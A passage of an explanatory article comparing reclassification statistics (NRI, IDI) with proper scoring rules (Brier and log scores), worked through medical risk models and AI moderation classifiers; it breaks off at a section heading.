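# Reclassification metrics and proper scoring rules in the evaluation of classifiers

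## Predictions, thresholds and the two ways a classifier can be good

Reclassification metrics and proper scoring rules are two families of measures for judging classifiers that output probabilities. Such a classifier takes a case, such as a patient, a message or a chatbot's paragraph, and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that something of interest is present, such as a tumour or a dangerous instruction. Reclassification metrics come from medicine, where statisticians proposed the best-known ones in 2008. They compare an old classifier with a new one by counting the cases whose predicted risk moves in the right direction under the new one. A proper scoring rule compares each classifier's probabilities with what happened, and nobody can expect to improve the score by reporting false probabilities.

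The two families of metrics can disagree about which of two classifiers is better. This matters when a hospital is considering adding a blood marker to its risk model, or when an AI company has retrained its chatbot's filter. They need to know which metric shows that the new version is better, and whether that metric can improve when the classifier has got worse.

### From a probability to a flag

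An *event* is what a classifier is meant to detect, and the *base rate*, called prevalence in medical writing, is the share of all cases that are events. Base rates vary enormously. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, as its example throughout. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%. Base rates in chatbot traffic can be much lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as extremely rare, and Cyber Daily quotes the company's estimate that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

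A *predicted probability* describes a group, even when a doctor gives it to one patient. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define a person's predicted risk as the probability of the event among people with the same values on the model's predictors. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% is in a group of women of whom, if the model is right, one in ten has cancer. Even with the best possible model, two women in that group can have the same value on every predictor and different outcomes, which does not mean the model is wrong.

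To act on a probability, somebody has to pick a *threshold*, the value at or above which the classifier flags a case. For ADNEX the usual recommendation is 10%, and a flag means advanced rather than conservative surgery. With that threshold the 894 women fall into four cells:

| | Malignant (event) | Benign (non-event) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10% or more) | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged (below 10%) | 20 | 296 |

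The *true-positive rate* is the share of events that the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-events that it flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. The threshold is deliberately low, which raises the false-positive rate. Van Calster and colleagues explain that choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. A higher threshold would spare some women with benign tumours an advanced operation but miss more malignant tumours.

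Neither rate gives the share of flags that are correct, because that share also depends on the base rate. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, in a study that a software company commissioned and paid for. The service's detector for social engineering (tricking people into handing over money, codes or access) flagged 92.5% of the harmful English messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half the test messages were harmful, so 95.7% of the flags were right. Now put the same two rates to work where 1% of messages are harmful. A thousand messages contain 10 harmful ones, of which the detector flags about 9, and 990 harmless ones, of which it flags about 43. Fewer than one flag in five is right. (Tuzhykov's own figure for this case is lower still, 8.3%, because he takes the pessimistic end of the error margin on both rates.)

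Classifiers that screen the outputs of AI systems have the same two layers, a score and a flag. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the threshold for turning scores into flags is internal to the service. A developer who wants a known threshold therefore has to set one on the scores.

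### Ranking and calibration

The probabilities themselves should have two separate properties. One is *discrimination*, which means that events get higher predictions than non-events. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* (1982) showed that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen person without it.

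If two dangerous outputs have predictions of 0.40 and 0.15, and three harmless ones have 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, there are six pairs of one dangerous and one harmless output. The dangerous output has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, perfect ranking gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91.

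The other is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) put it in *Calibration*, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the event. ADNEX was less well calibrated than its AUC might suggest. Its predictions for the 894 women added up to roughly 350 malignant tumours, but there were 434.

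A classifier can have either property without the other. Suppose it predicts the base rate for every case. Its calibration is then perfect and its discrimination nil, since every pair is a tie. For the reverse, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) imagines a model that returns a sliver more than 0.5 for every event and a sliver less than 0.5 for every non-event. The AUC is 1, yet cases with a prediction of about 0.5 turn out to be events either always or never. (The paper calls this model maximally miscalibrated, which goes a little far, since a prediction can miss by more than a half. The example works all the same.)

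The AUC cannot register such faults, and the proof is short. Let *h* be any strictly increasing function, for instance division by 100. Take the prediction for an event, *p*₁, and the prediction for a non-event, *p*₀. Then

*p*₁ > *p*₀ exactly when *h*(*p*₁) > *h*(*p*₀).

Applying a strictly increasing function to the predictions keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUC, which depends only on that order, does not change. The function must be strictly increasing because one that maps two different predictions to the same value creates ties. *proxymate* (2026) gives this argument and concludes that if a classifier ranks badly, rescaling its output will not help, and the remedy is new features or a different model.

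Van Calster and colleagues divide ADNEX's predicted risks by 100, so a woman's predicted risk of 90% becomes 0.9%. The AUC stays at 0.91, but no prediction can now exceed 1%. At the 10% threshold, nobody gets advanced surgery, and the number of malignant tumours that the model misses rises from 20 to 434.

One could object that nobody would leave the threshold at 10% after such a change, since dividing it by 100 as well would restore every decision. I think this objection is correct but limited, and it helps identify the problem.

 

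Calibration matters when someone sets the threshold without looking at this particular classifier's output, whether by weighing the harm of a false positive against that of a false negative or by reusing the cut-off from an earlier version. A developer who finds a cut-off by trial on labelled examples needs only good ranking, at least until the classifier changes. OpenAI's guide warns that policies relying on the scores from its moderation service may need recalibration over time, because the company keeps upgrading the underlying model.

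Real classifiers show milder versions of the same failure. The 2019 paper on calibration describes a comparison of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked NICE Framingham for a difference of 0.005 and treated nearly twice as many men.

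The risk score from Tuzhykov's detector for gambling harm had an AUC of 1.000 on the English messages, so some cut-off on that score would have caught every harmful message and flagged no harmless one. But Tuzhykov counted the detector's recommended actions as its flags, and these missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

Published evaluations often cover only the ranking. According to the 2019 paper, systematic reviews of medical prediction models have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that the model's scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policy, which is a claim about calibration. As evidence, it gives the AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against the true-positive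 rate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also gives only the AUPRC, with values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like the AUC, the AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so every value would be the same if the scores were divided by 100. The claim about calibration may well be true, but these figures are not evidence for it.

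*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) concludes that the AUC is unsuitable as an overall measure of performance. This does not mean the AUC should be dropped. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of the ADNEX paper, lists the AUC and a calibration plot as separate essentials, along with a measure of how useful the resulting decisions are and a plot of the predictions for events and non-events.

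### A population of 1,000 outputs

With real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a measure has rewarded the right classifier. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models for ovarian cancer, varying the training sample, the type of model and the way of handling the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93. Yet even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the predicted probabilities for a single patient spanned 0.39 on average. Models that performed well overall could therefore disagree widely about the same woman, and nobody could tell from the data which prediction was right.

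An invented population avoids the difficulty. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and the event is that an output is in fact dangerous. The outputs fall into two groups:

| Group | Outputs | Chance that each is dangerous | Expected dangerous | Expected harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 |
| Higher risk | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

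The base rate is set at 10%, far above the rates that OpenAI reports for its own traffic, only to keep the arithmetic easy. At 0.05%, a thousand outputs would contain 0.5 dangerous ones on average. At 10%, they would contain 100 on average, though a particular batch could easily contain 90 or 110.

We also assume that no available information distinguishes the dangerous outputs in a group from the rest. The 40 dangerous outputs among the 800 have no word or topic that the other 760 lack, so a classifier would have no basis for giving some of the 800 a higher prediction than others. The best possible predictions are therefore 5% for every output in the first group and 30% for every output in the second.

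Even these predictions rank outputs imperfectly. If one dangerous and one harmless output are drawn at random, the dangerous one has the higher prediction 51% of the time, the two tie 43% of the time, and the harmless one has the higher prediction 6% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.72. No classifier can expect a higher AUC here, because the available information limits how well the outputs can be ranked.

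Suppose a second classifier sorts the outputs into the same two groups but assigns them different probabilities. It adds no information about any output, and its ranking is the same as long as the second group still has the higher probability, but its probabilities are false. A measure that scores it as better than the first classifier is therefore flawed.

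## How reclassification statistics are calculated

The best-known reclassification statistics came out of a practical problem in cardiology. By the mid-2000s, doctors could estimate a person's risk of heart disease fairly well from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, and researchers kept proposing new blood markers to add. A common way to judge a marker was to compare the AUCs of models fitted with and without it, but the differences were tiny. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) describes two examples. A biomarker score raised the AUC of a model for cardiovascular disease from 0.76 to 0.77. In women, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and a parental history of heart attack together raised the AUC from 0.805 to 0.808.

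The AUC is hard to raise because a good model already ranks most pairs correctly. A new marker has to reverse more incorrectly ranked pairs than correctly ranked ones. If the old predictions for two people are 2% and 30%, a marker of modest strength will rarely change their order.

Some researchers concluded that doctors would have to wait for stronger markers. Others thought the AUC was the wrong measure and used the *reclassification table*, which cross-tabulates people's risk categories under the two models. In the study of women, about 30% of participants changed category under the new model, although the AUC had risen by only 0.003.

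But a change of category can be for the worse, so the 30% is not evidence of improvement. Michael Pencina, a statistician at Boston University, and his co-authors proposed checking each change against what later happened to the person. Their paper, published online in 2007 and in print in 2008, introduced the *net reclassification improvement* (NRI) and the *integrated discrimination improvement* (IDI). In 2011, Pencina and two co-authors added a version of the NRI that does not use risk categories.

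The NRI spread quickly, above all in research on heart disease. By 2013 about 500 papers had cited the original article and used the term "net reclassification index", another name for the NRI. Researchers still report it. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (Gabriel, Kittisut and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural network that reads heart scans with several older methods of predicting heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The strongest of these was a model that uses 70 measurements of the heart's shape. The network's AUC was 0.040 higher than this model's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). The category-free NRI was 0.551 (95% confidence interval 0.272 to 0.856). The same kind of contrast between the AUC and the NRI had prompted the NRI's introduction nearly twenty years earlier. The paper also gives the Brier score (the mean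 squared difference between prediction and outcome) and the expected calibration error (the average gap between predictions and observed frequencies).

### The NRI step by step

The calculation starts with two reclassification tables, one for the people who had the event and one for those who did not. Moving up means that the new model puts a person in a higher risk category than the old one did. Then

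NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | non-event) − P(up | non-event)],

where P(up | event) is the share of events that move up, and so on. The first bracket is the event component and the second is the non-event component. Each lies between −1 and 1, so the NRI lies between −2 and 2.

Pencina and colleagues calculated the NRI for 3,264 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, comparing a model without HDL cholesterol to one that included it. They used three categories of ten-year risk: below 6%, 6% to 20%, and above 20%. Of the 183 people who developed heart disease, 29 moved to a higher category under the new model and 7 moved to a lower one, which gives an event component of 22/183, or 0.120. Of the 3,081 who did not, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, which gives a non-event component of 1/3,081, or almost zero. The NRI was 0.121, with a p-value below 0.001, while the AUC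 rose from 0.762 to 0.774, with a p-value of 0.092.

Pencina and colleagues considered this an improvement that the AUC alone would not have shown. They still wanted the AUC to be the first criterion, and they warned that the NRI depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of categories. The regression had already shown that HDL carries information about heart disease (p < 0.0001). The NRI added a measure of how much HDL helps. In the table, a net 22 people out of 183 moved to a higher category.

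Whether a move is correct depends on whether it is judged by the person's outcome or by their risk. Pencina and colleagues imagine 100 people whom a new model moves from the 10% to 20% risk category into the one above 20%, and 25 of them go on to have the event. By their count, the new model places 25 people better and 75 worse. But if all 100 have a risk of 25%, the category above 20% is the right one for all of them, including the 75 who stay healthy.

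*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends a test that follows from this second view. Within each cell of the reclassification table, the researcher compares the observed frequency of events with each model's average prediction. By this test, the 100 people moved to the correct risk category, since 25% of them had the event.

In the invented population of 1,000 AI outputs, suppose the old classifier gives every output the base rate of 10%, and the new one gives the best possible predictions (5% for 800 outputs and 30% for 200). With a threshold of 20%, the new classifier flags the 200 and the old one flags nothing. On average, 60 of the 100 dangerous outputs move up, and so do 140 of the 900 harmless ones. The NRI is 0.600 − 0.156 = 0.444. The 140 harmless outputs reduce the NRI even though 30% is the correct probability for them, so an NRI far below its maximum of 2 does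 not necessarily mean that the new classifier has a fault.

### With two categories, the NRI is an old measure

When there is only one threshold, moving up means going from unflagged to flagged. The events that the new model flags are those that both models flag plus those that move up. The events that the old model flags are those that both flag plus those that move down. Subtracting one from the other leaves

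P(up | event) − P(down | event) = new true-positive rate − old true-positive rate.

The same subtraction among non-events gives the change in the false-positive rate, and the NRI takes it with a minus sign. So with two categories

NRI = change in true-positive rate − change in false-positive rate.

The two rates for each model are therefore enough to calculate the NRI, but they cannot be recovered from it. An NRI of 0.10 could mean that the new model catches an additional 10% of the events without wrongly flagging any more non-events, or that it catches an additional 30% of the events and wrongly flags an additional 20% of the non-events.

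### Calcium in the coronary arteries

This matters, for example, in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, another American study. A CT scan can measure calcium buildup in the heart's arteries. The old model estimated the five-year risk of coronary heart disease from the standard risk factors and race, and the new model added the calcium score. Of 5,878 participants, 209 had a coronary event. Each cell below gives the number of events, then the number of non-events.

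| Old model | New model: below 3% | New model: 3% to 10% | New model: above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 34 / 3,276 | 22 / 408 | 1 / 5 |
| 3% to 10% | 15 / 697 | 52 / 791 | 48 / 244 |
| Above 10% | 2 / 30 | 7 / 63 | 28 / 155 |

With 10% as the only threshold, 1 + 48 = 49 events move up (the top two cells of the last column) and 2 + 7 = 9 move down (the first two cells of the last row), so the event component is (49 − 9)/209 = 0.191. Among non-events, 5 + 244 = 249 move up and 30 + 63 = 93 move down, so the non-event component is (93 − 249)/5,669, or about −0.0275. The NRI is the sum of the two components, 0.164.

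The new model has a positive NRI but makes more errors than the old one at the 10% threshold. The old model missed 172 events and flagged 248 non-events, for a total of 420 errors. The new model missed 132 events and flagged 404 non-events, for a total of 536. Some researchers routinely interpret a positive NRI as an improvement. For example, *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score for Asian and American Indian Women Service Members* states in its methods that a positive value indicates better prediction.

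The two results differ because the NRI adds two shares with different denominators. One event is 1/209 of the events, and one non-event is 1/5,669 of the non-events, so in the sum one event weighs as much as 27 non-events. If we instead weight each component by its group's share of the population, with a base rate of 3.6%, we get

0.036 × 0.191 + 0.964 × (−0.0275) ≈ −0.020.

This is the net change in the share of people classified correctly at the threshold. It corresponds to the 116 additional errors among 5,878 people.

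For the same reason, the NRI is not the proportion of patients whom the new model classifies better, though published papers have described it that way. The new model moved 142 of the 5,878 people (2.4%) in the right direction, 49 with events who moved up and 93 without events who moved down, and it moved another 4.4% in the wrong direction. In Gabriel and colleagues' comparison of their network with the calcium score, the category-free NRI is 1.059, which cannot be a proportion because it is greater than 1.

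A plain count of errors treats a missed coronary event and an unnecessary treatment as equally bad, which few doctors would accept, so the 116 errors do not show that doctors should do without the calcium score. The new model flags 156 more non-events and 40 more events, or about four non-events for each event. As in the ovarian example, a threshold of 10% allows up to nine false positives for each true positive, so the trade-off is a good one by that standard.

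The event rates among people who moved support the same conclusion. Of the 298 who moved above the 10% threshold, 16% had an event, and of the 102 who moved below it, 9% did. Both groups' observed risk was therefore on the same side of the threshold as their new classification, though only just for those who moved down.

So the NRI points in the right direction here, but for a poor reason. Its weight of 27 to 1 comes from the number of people who fell ill, not from a comparison of harms. The weight becomes extreme when events are rarer. At one event in 2,000, OpenAI's estimate for suicidal messages, one event would count as much as 1,999 non-events. A filter could then wrongly flag very many harmless messages and still have a positive NRI. As a remedy, the 2011 paper offered a weighted NRI, in which the user sets the value of each kind of correct decision.

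The simplest precaution is to report the two components separately. A reader of the calcium study who sees +0.191 and −0.0275, along with the numbers of events and non-events, can apply whatever weights seem reasonable. Reporting the true-positive rates (18% and 37%) and false-positive rates (4.4% and 7.1%) is even clearer when there is only one threshold.

### Three or more categories

Doctors often use more than two risk categories because they have more than two treatment options. Suppose people with a risk below 3% get no treatment, those between 3% and 10% get advice on diet and exercise, and those above 10% also get drugs. With both thresholds, 71 of the events in the calcium study move up and 24 move down, while 790 of the non-events move down and 657 move up. The event component is 0.225, the non-event component is 0.023, and the NRI is 0.248.

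The non-event component was negative with the 10% threshold alone and is now positive, although the models and the people are the same. The sign changed because the 697 non-events who moved from the middle category to the lowest now count as improvements, and they outnumber the 244 who moved from the middle category to the highest.

The net reclassification improvement gives every move to a higher risk category a value of 1 and every move to a lower one a value of −1, so it does not show whether the benefits of reclassification outweigh the harms. Suppose there are three categories, and people in the middle one receive advice on diet while people in the highest also receive drugs. A healthy person who moves down from the middle category and avoids unnecessary advice cancels out a healthy person who moves up from it and starts taking unnecessary drugs. A patient who later has a heart attack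 and moves from the highest category to the lowest, losing both treatments, counts the same as one who moves to the middle category and loses only the drugs.

In the table, the new model puts 314 fewer non-events above 3% and 156 more above 10%. If unnecessary drug treatment is more than about twice as bad as unnecessary advice, the healthy participants are worse off overall, even though the non-event component is positive. Readers cannot tell this from the value of 0.023. Analysts could give each type of move its own weight, but agreeing on the weights is hard, and that difficulty does not justify making them all equal. A table of how many events and non-events each model puts in each category avoids the need to agree on weights.

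The choice of categories also has a large effect on the size of the NRI. These are the values for the same two models in the calcium study:

| Categories | Event component | Non-event component | NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 3% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| One threshold, 10% | 0.191 | −0.0275 | 0.164 |
| Two thresholds, 3% and 10% | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.248 |
| Category-free | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.697 |

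Two studies that report NRIs of 0.08 and 0.25 may therefore have found the same improvement. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* considers reclassification tables most useful when researchers have fixed the categories in advance and doctors can act on them. Where no such categories exist, it suggests setting cutoffs at half the base rate, the base rate and twice the base rate. This at least prevents researchers from choosing the cutoffs after seeing the results.

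### The category-free NRI

The category-free NRI, or continuous NRI, does not use risk categories. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* presents it as an extension for cases where clinical practice has none. The formula is the same, except that "up" means any rise in a person's predicted probability and "down" means any fall. In the invented population, the predicted probability rises from 10% to 30% for every output in the higher-risk group and falls from 10% to 5% for every output in the lower-risk group. Among dangerous outputs 60% move up and 40% down, and among harmless ones 84.4% move down and 15.6% up. The category-free NRI is 0.200 + 0.689 = 0.889.

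The size of a change doesn't matter, so a predicted risk that rose from 10% to 10.001% would count as much as one that rose from 10% to 90%. Small changes are common. In the calcium study, the new five-year risk was within 1% of the old one for 21% of the events and 53% of the non-events. Hardly any of those changes could affect a treatment decision. A rise from 60% to 70% wouldn't affect the decision either if doctors treat everyone above 10%.

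A further difficulty is that the category-free NRI can stay the same while the benefit of a marker shrinks to almost nothing. In one set of four examples, the old model's AUC ranges from 0.5 to 0.99, the new marker is the same each time, and the category-free NRI is 0.622 in all four. A short derivation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the marker *Y* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 0 among non-events and 0.8 among events. Suppose also that within each of these two groups *Y* is independent of everything in the old model. Bayes' theorem then gives

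new log odds = old log odds + 0.8*Y* − 0.32.

The prediction rises exactly when 0.8*Y* is greater than 0.32, which means when *Y* is greater than 0.4. This condition doesn't depend on the old prediction, so whether a person's risk was 1% or 90% before, it goes up if the marker is above 0.4 and down if it is below. The marker is above 0.4 in 65.5% of events and below 0.4 in 65.5% of non-events. Each component is therefore 0.655 − 0.345, or 0.311 using unrounded percentages, and the NRI is 0.622 whatever the old model was.

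The AUC behaves very differently. If the old model's log odds also follow normal distributions with equal spread in the two groups, the results are:

| AUC of old model | AUC of new model | Gain in AUC | Category-free NRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.622 |
| 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.045 | 0.622 |
| 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.622 |
| 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.622 |

This constancy can be seen as an advantage, because it makes the category-free NRI a measure of the marker's own strength, regardless of the model it is added to. But a hospital that already has a model with an AUC of 0.99 cannot tell from an NRI of 0.622 whether the marker is worth buying for use with that model. There is also no established standard for which values count as large.

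The underlying reason is that the category-free NRI is not a difference between two scores. To compare two models by AUC, we calculate the AUC of each and subtract. There is no corresponding number for a single model here, only a comparison of the old and new predictions for each person. This can lead to absurd results. Take three classifiers that give identical predictions for all non-events and the following predictions for three events:

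| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Event 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Event 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Replacing A with B moves two events up and one down, for an NRI of 1/3. Replacing B with C does the same, and so does replacing C with A. A company that adopted every new version with a positive NRI would therefore end up back at A. All three classifiers assign the events the same three probabilities in a different order, so their AUCs are equal.

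### The IDI

The IDI, which belongs to the original paper, takes account of how far each prediction moves. Pencina and colleagues reached it from the NRI by imagining categories so fine that each person has a separate one. Any change in prediction is then a move up or down. Instead of counting each move as 1 or −1, they used the change in the predicted probability itself. The result is

IDI = (mean change in prediction among events) − (mean change in prediction among non-events).

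Rearranging the terms shows that the IDI is the new model's *discrimination slope* minus the old model's. The discrimination slope, which the psychologist J. Frank Yates introduced in 1982, is the mean prediction among events minus the mean prediction among non-events. Because each model has its own slope, the IDI cannot favor model A over B, B over C, and C over A, as the category-free NRI can.

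In the Framingham example, adding HDL raised the mean prediction among events from 0.120 to 0.128 and lowered it among non-events from 0.0570 to 0.0566. The slope rose from about 0.063 to 0.071. Pencina and colleagues report an IDI of 0.009 (the rounded means give slightly less), which they describe as statistically significant but small. The NRI in the same data was 0.121, but it is on a different scale from the IDI, so readers need to know which statistic is being reported to interpret its value.

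The IDI is also the average of the two-category NRI over all thresholds between 0 and 1. An event with a prediction of 0.30 is flagged at every threshold from 0 to 0.30, which is 30% of all possible thresholds. The true-positive rate averaged over all thresholds is therefore the mean prediction among events, and the average false-positive rate is likewise the mean prediction among non-events.

This holds in the invented population. The new classifier's slope is 0.200 − 0.089 = 0.111, and the old one's is 0, because it gives every output the same prediction. The two-category NRI is 0.444 at thresholds between 5% and 30%, and 0 at all others, because there both classifiers flag everything or both flag nothing. Its average over all thresholds is 0.25 × 0.444 = 0.111, the same as the difference in slopes.

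This average gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 10%. Thresholds above 20% make up four-fifths of the range, yet in the Framingham data the model with HDL gave only 138 of the 3,264 people a risk above 20%. A doctor who treats at 10% therefore learns little from the average. Pencina and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the thresholds that matter in practice, but that requires choosing thresholds, which the IDI was supposed to make unnecessary.

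The IDI uses the predicted probabilities themselves, so it also depends on calibration, as Pencina and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper. For instance, dividing every prediction by 100 also divides the discrimination slope by 100. They propose multiplying the predictions by the ratio of the observed event rate to the mean prediction, which would undo such a change. This correction does not change predictions that are right on average but too extreme, and these can raise the IDI without any new information.

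## What makes a scoring rule proper

We can use algebra to work out whether false predictions could improve a measure before anyone collects data. Suppose a forecaster believes that an output has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and her employer will later penalise her by a fixed formula. She can report any number. If a number other than 30% has a lower expected penalty, she has a reason to report it instead of what she believes.

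Let *q* be the true probability of the event and *p* the forecast. A *scoring rule* sets one penalty, *S*(*p*, 1), for when the event occurs and another, *S*(*p*, 0), for when it does not. The expected score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every value of *q*, no forecast has a lower expected score than *p* = *q*. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed, because they treat scores as rewards.

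Some measures, such as the AUC, can only be calculated for a set of cases, so they don't assign a penalty to each case. Van Calster and colleagues extend the idea of properness to these measures by comparing a measure's expected value under true and false probabilities. They call a measure *semi-proper* if false probabilities can score as well as the true ones in expectation but no better, and *improper* if false probabilities can score better.

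The true probability depends on the available information. In the invented population, it is 5% for the 800 lower-risk outputs and 30% for the 200 higher-risk ones. A classifier with access to the outcomes would score better than these predictions under any sensible measure. Van Calster and colleagues therefore rule out alterations that use the outcomes, which they call leakage, when they test whether a measure is proper.

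### How the mean absolute error favours false certainty

The *mean absolute error* is a natural but improper way to score forecasts. It is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome over all cases. If the forecast is 0.3, the error is 0.7 when the event occurs and 0.3 when it does not.

If the true probability is 0.3, the honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A forecast of 0 has an error of 1 when the event occurs, which is 30% of the time, and no error otherwise, so the forecaster can lower the expected error to 0.30 by claiming that the event is impossible.

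In general the expected error is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*),

which is a straight line in *p*. When *q* is below one half the line slopes upwards, so the lowest point is at *p* = 0. When *q* is above one half, the lowest point is at *p* = 1. Only at exactly one half does the forecast make no difference. The best strategy is therefore almost always to round to certainty.

In the invented population, the best possible predictions have a mean absolute error of 0.16. A classifier that gives every output a probability of 0 has a lower error, 0.10, although it provides no information and would let all 100 dangerous outputs through.

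### The Brier score

Squaring the error removes the fault. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where the outcome *y* is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. For one case its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true probability. The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero when she reports the true probability and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With *q* = 0.3, the expected score is 0.21 for the honest forecast, 0.30 for a forecast of 0, and 0.70 for a forecast of 1. The result holds for any number of cases, because the expected mean score is lowest when every forecast equals the true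 probability for its case.

The formula also shows that a moderate error adds little to the expected score. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a forecast error of 0.1 adds only 0.01, whatever the true probability. However, if the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected score of a perfect forecast rises by 0.07. Much of the difference between Brier scores from different places may therefore come from the cases rather than the models.

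It is tempting to think that any penalty that grows faster than the error would work as well as the square. It would not. If the penalty is the error raised to a power *k* greater than 1, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the best forecast as

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*q*/(1 − *q*)]^(1/(*k* − 1)).

The odds of the best report equal the true odds for every *q* only if *k* = 2. If the true probability is 0.3, the best report is 0.43 when *k* = 4, so the forecaster gains by moving her report toward 0.5. When *k* = 1.5, the best report is 0.16, and she gains by making her forecast more extreme.

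Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give the general condition for a penalty φ that depends only on the size of the error to be proper. The ratio φ′(*t*)/*t* must be the same at *t* as at 1 − *t*, where φ′(*t*) is the slope of the penalty at an error of *t*. For the square, this ratio is always 2. For the fourth power, it is 4*t*², which fails the condition.

### The log score

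The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.3 receives a penalty of −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if the event occurs and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it does not. Gneiting traces the score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and machine-learning researchers call it log loss or cross-entropy.

Its expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Subtracting the expected value for the honest forecast leaves the excess

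*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)],

a quantity called *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. To prove that it is never negative, we need only the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality at *x* = 1 alone. Applied to each term of the excess with its sign reversed, this gives

*q* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] ≤ (*p* − *q*) + [(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)] = 0.

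The excess is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only if *p* = *q*, so the log score is also strictly proper. If *q* is 0 or 1, one term drops out and the result follows directly.

These are the expected scores under all three rules when the true probability is 0.3:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
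| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | infinite |

If the true probability is 0.3, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score because both are off by 0.2, but the expected log score is clearly worse for 0.1. The expected Brier score is always better for whichever of two forecasts is closer to the true probability, a property that Hoessly calls order preservation. The log score lacks this property, since its expected value is better for a forecast of 0.5 than for one of 0.12, even though 0.12 is closer to 0.3.

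### How much a confident mistake should cost

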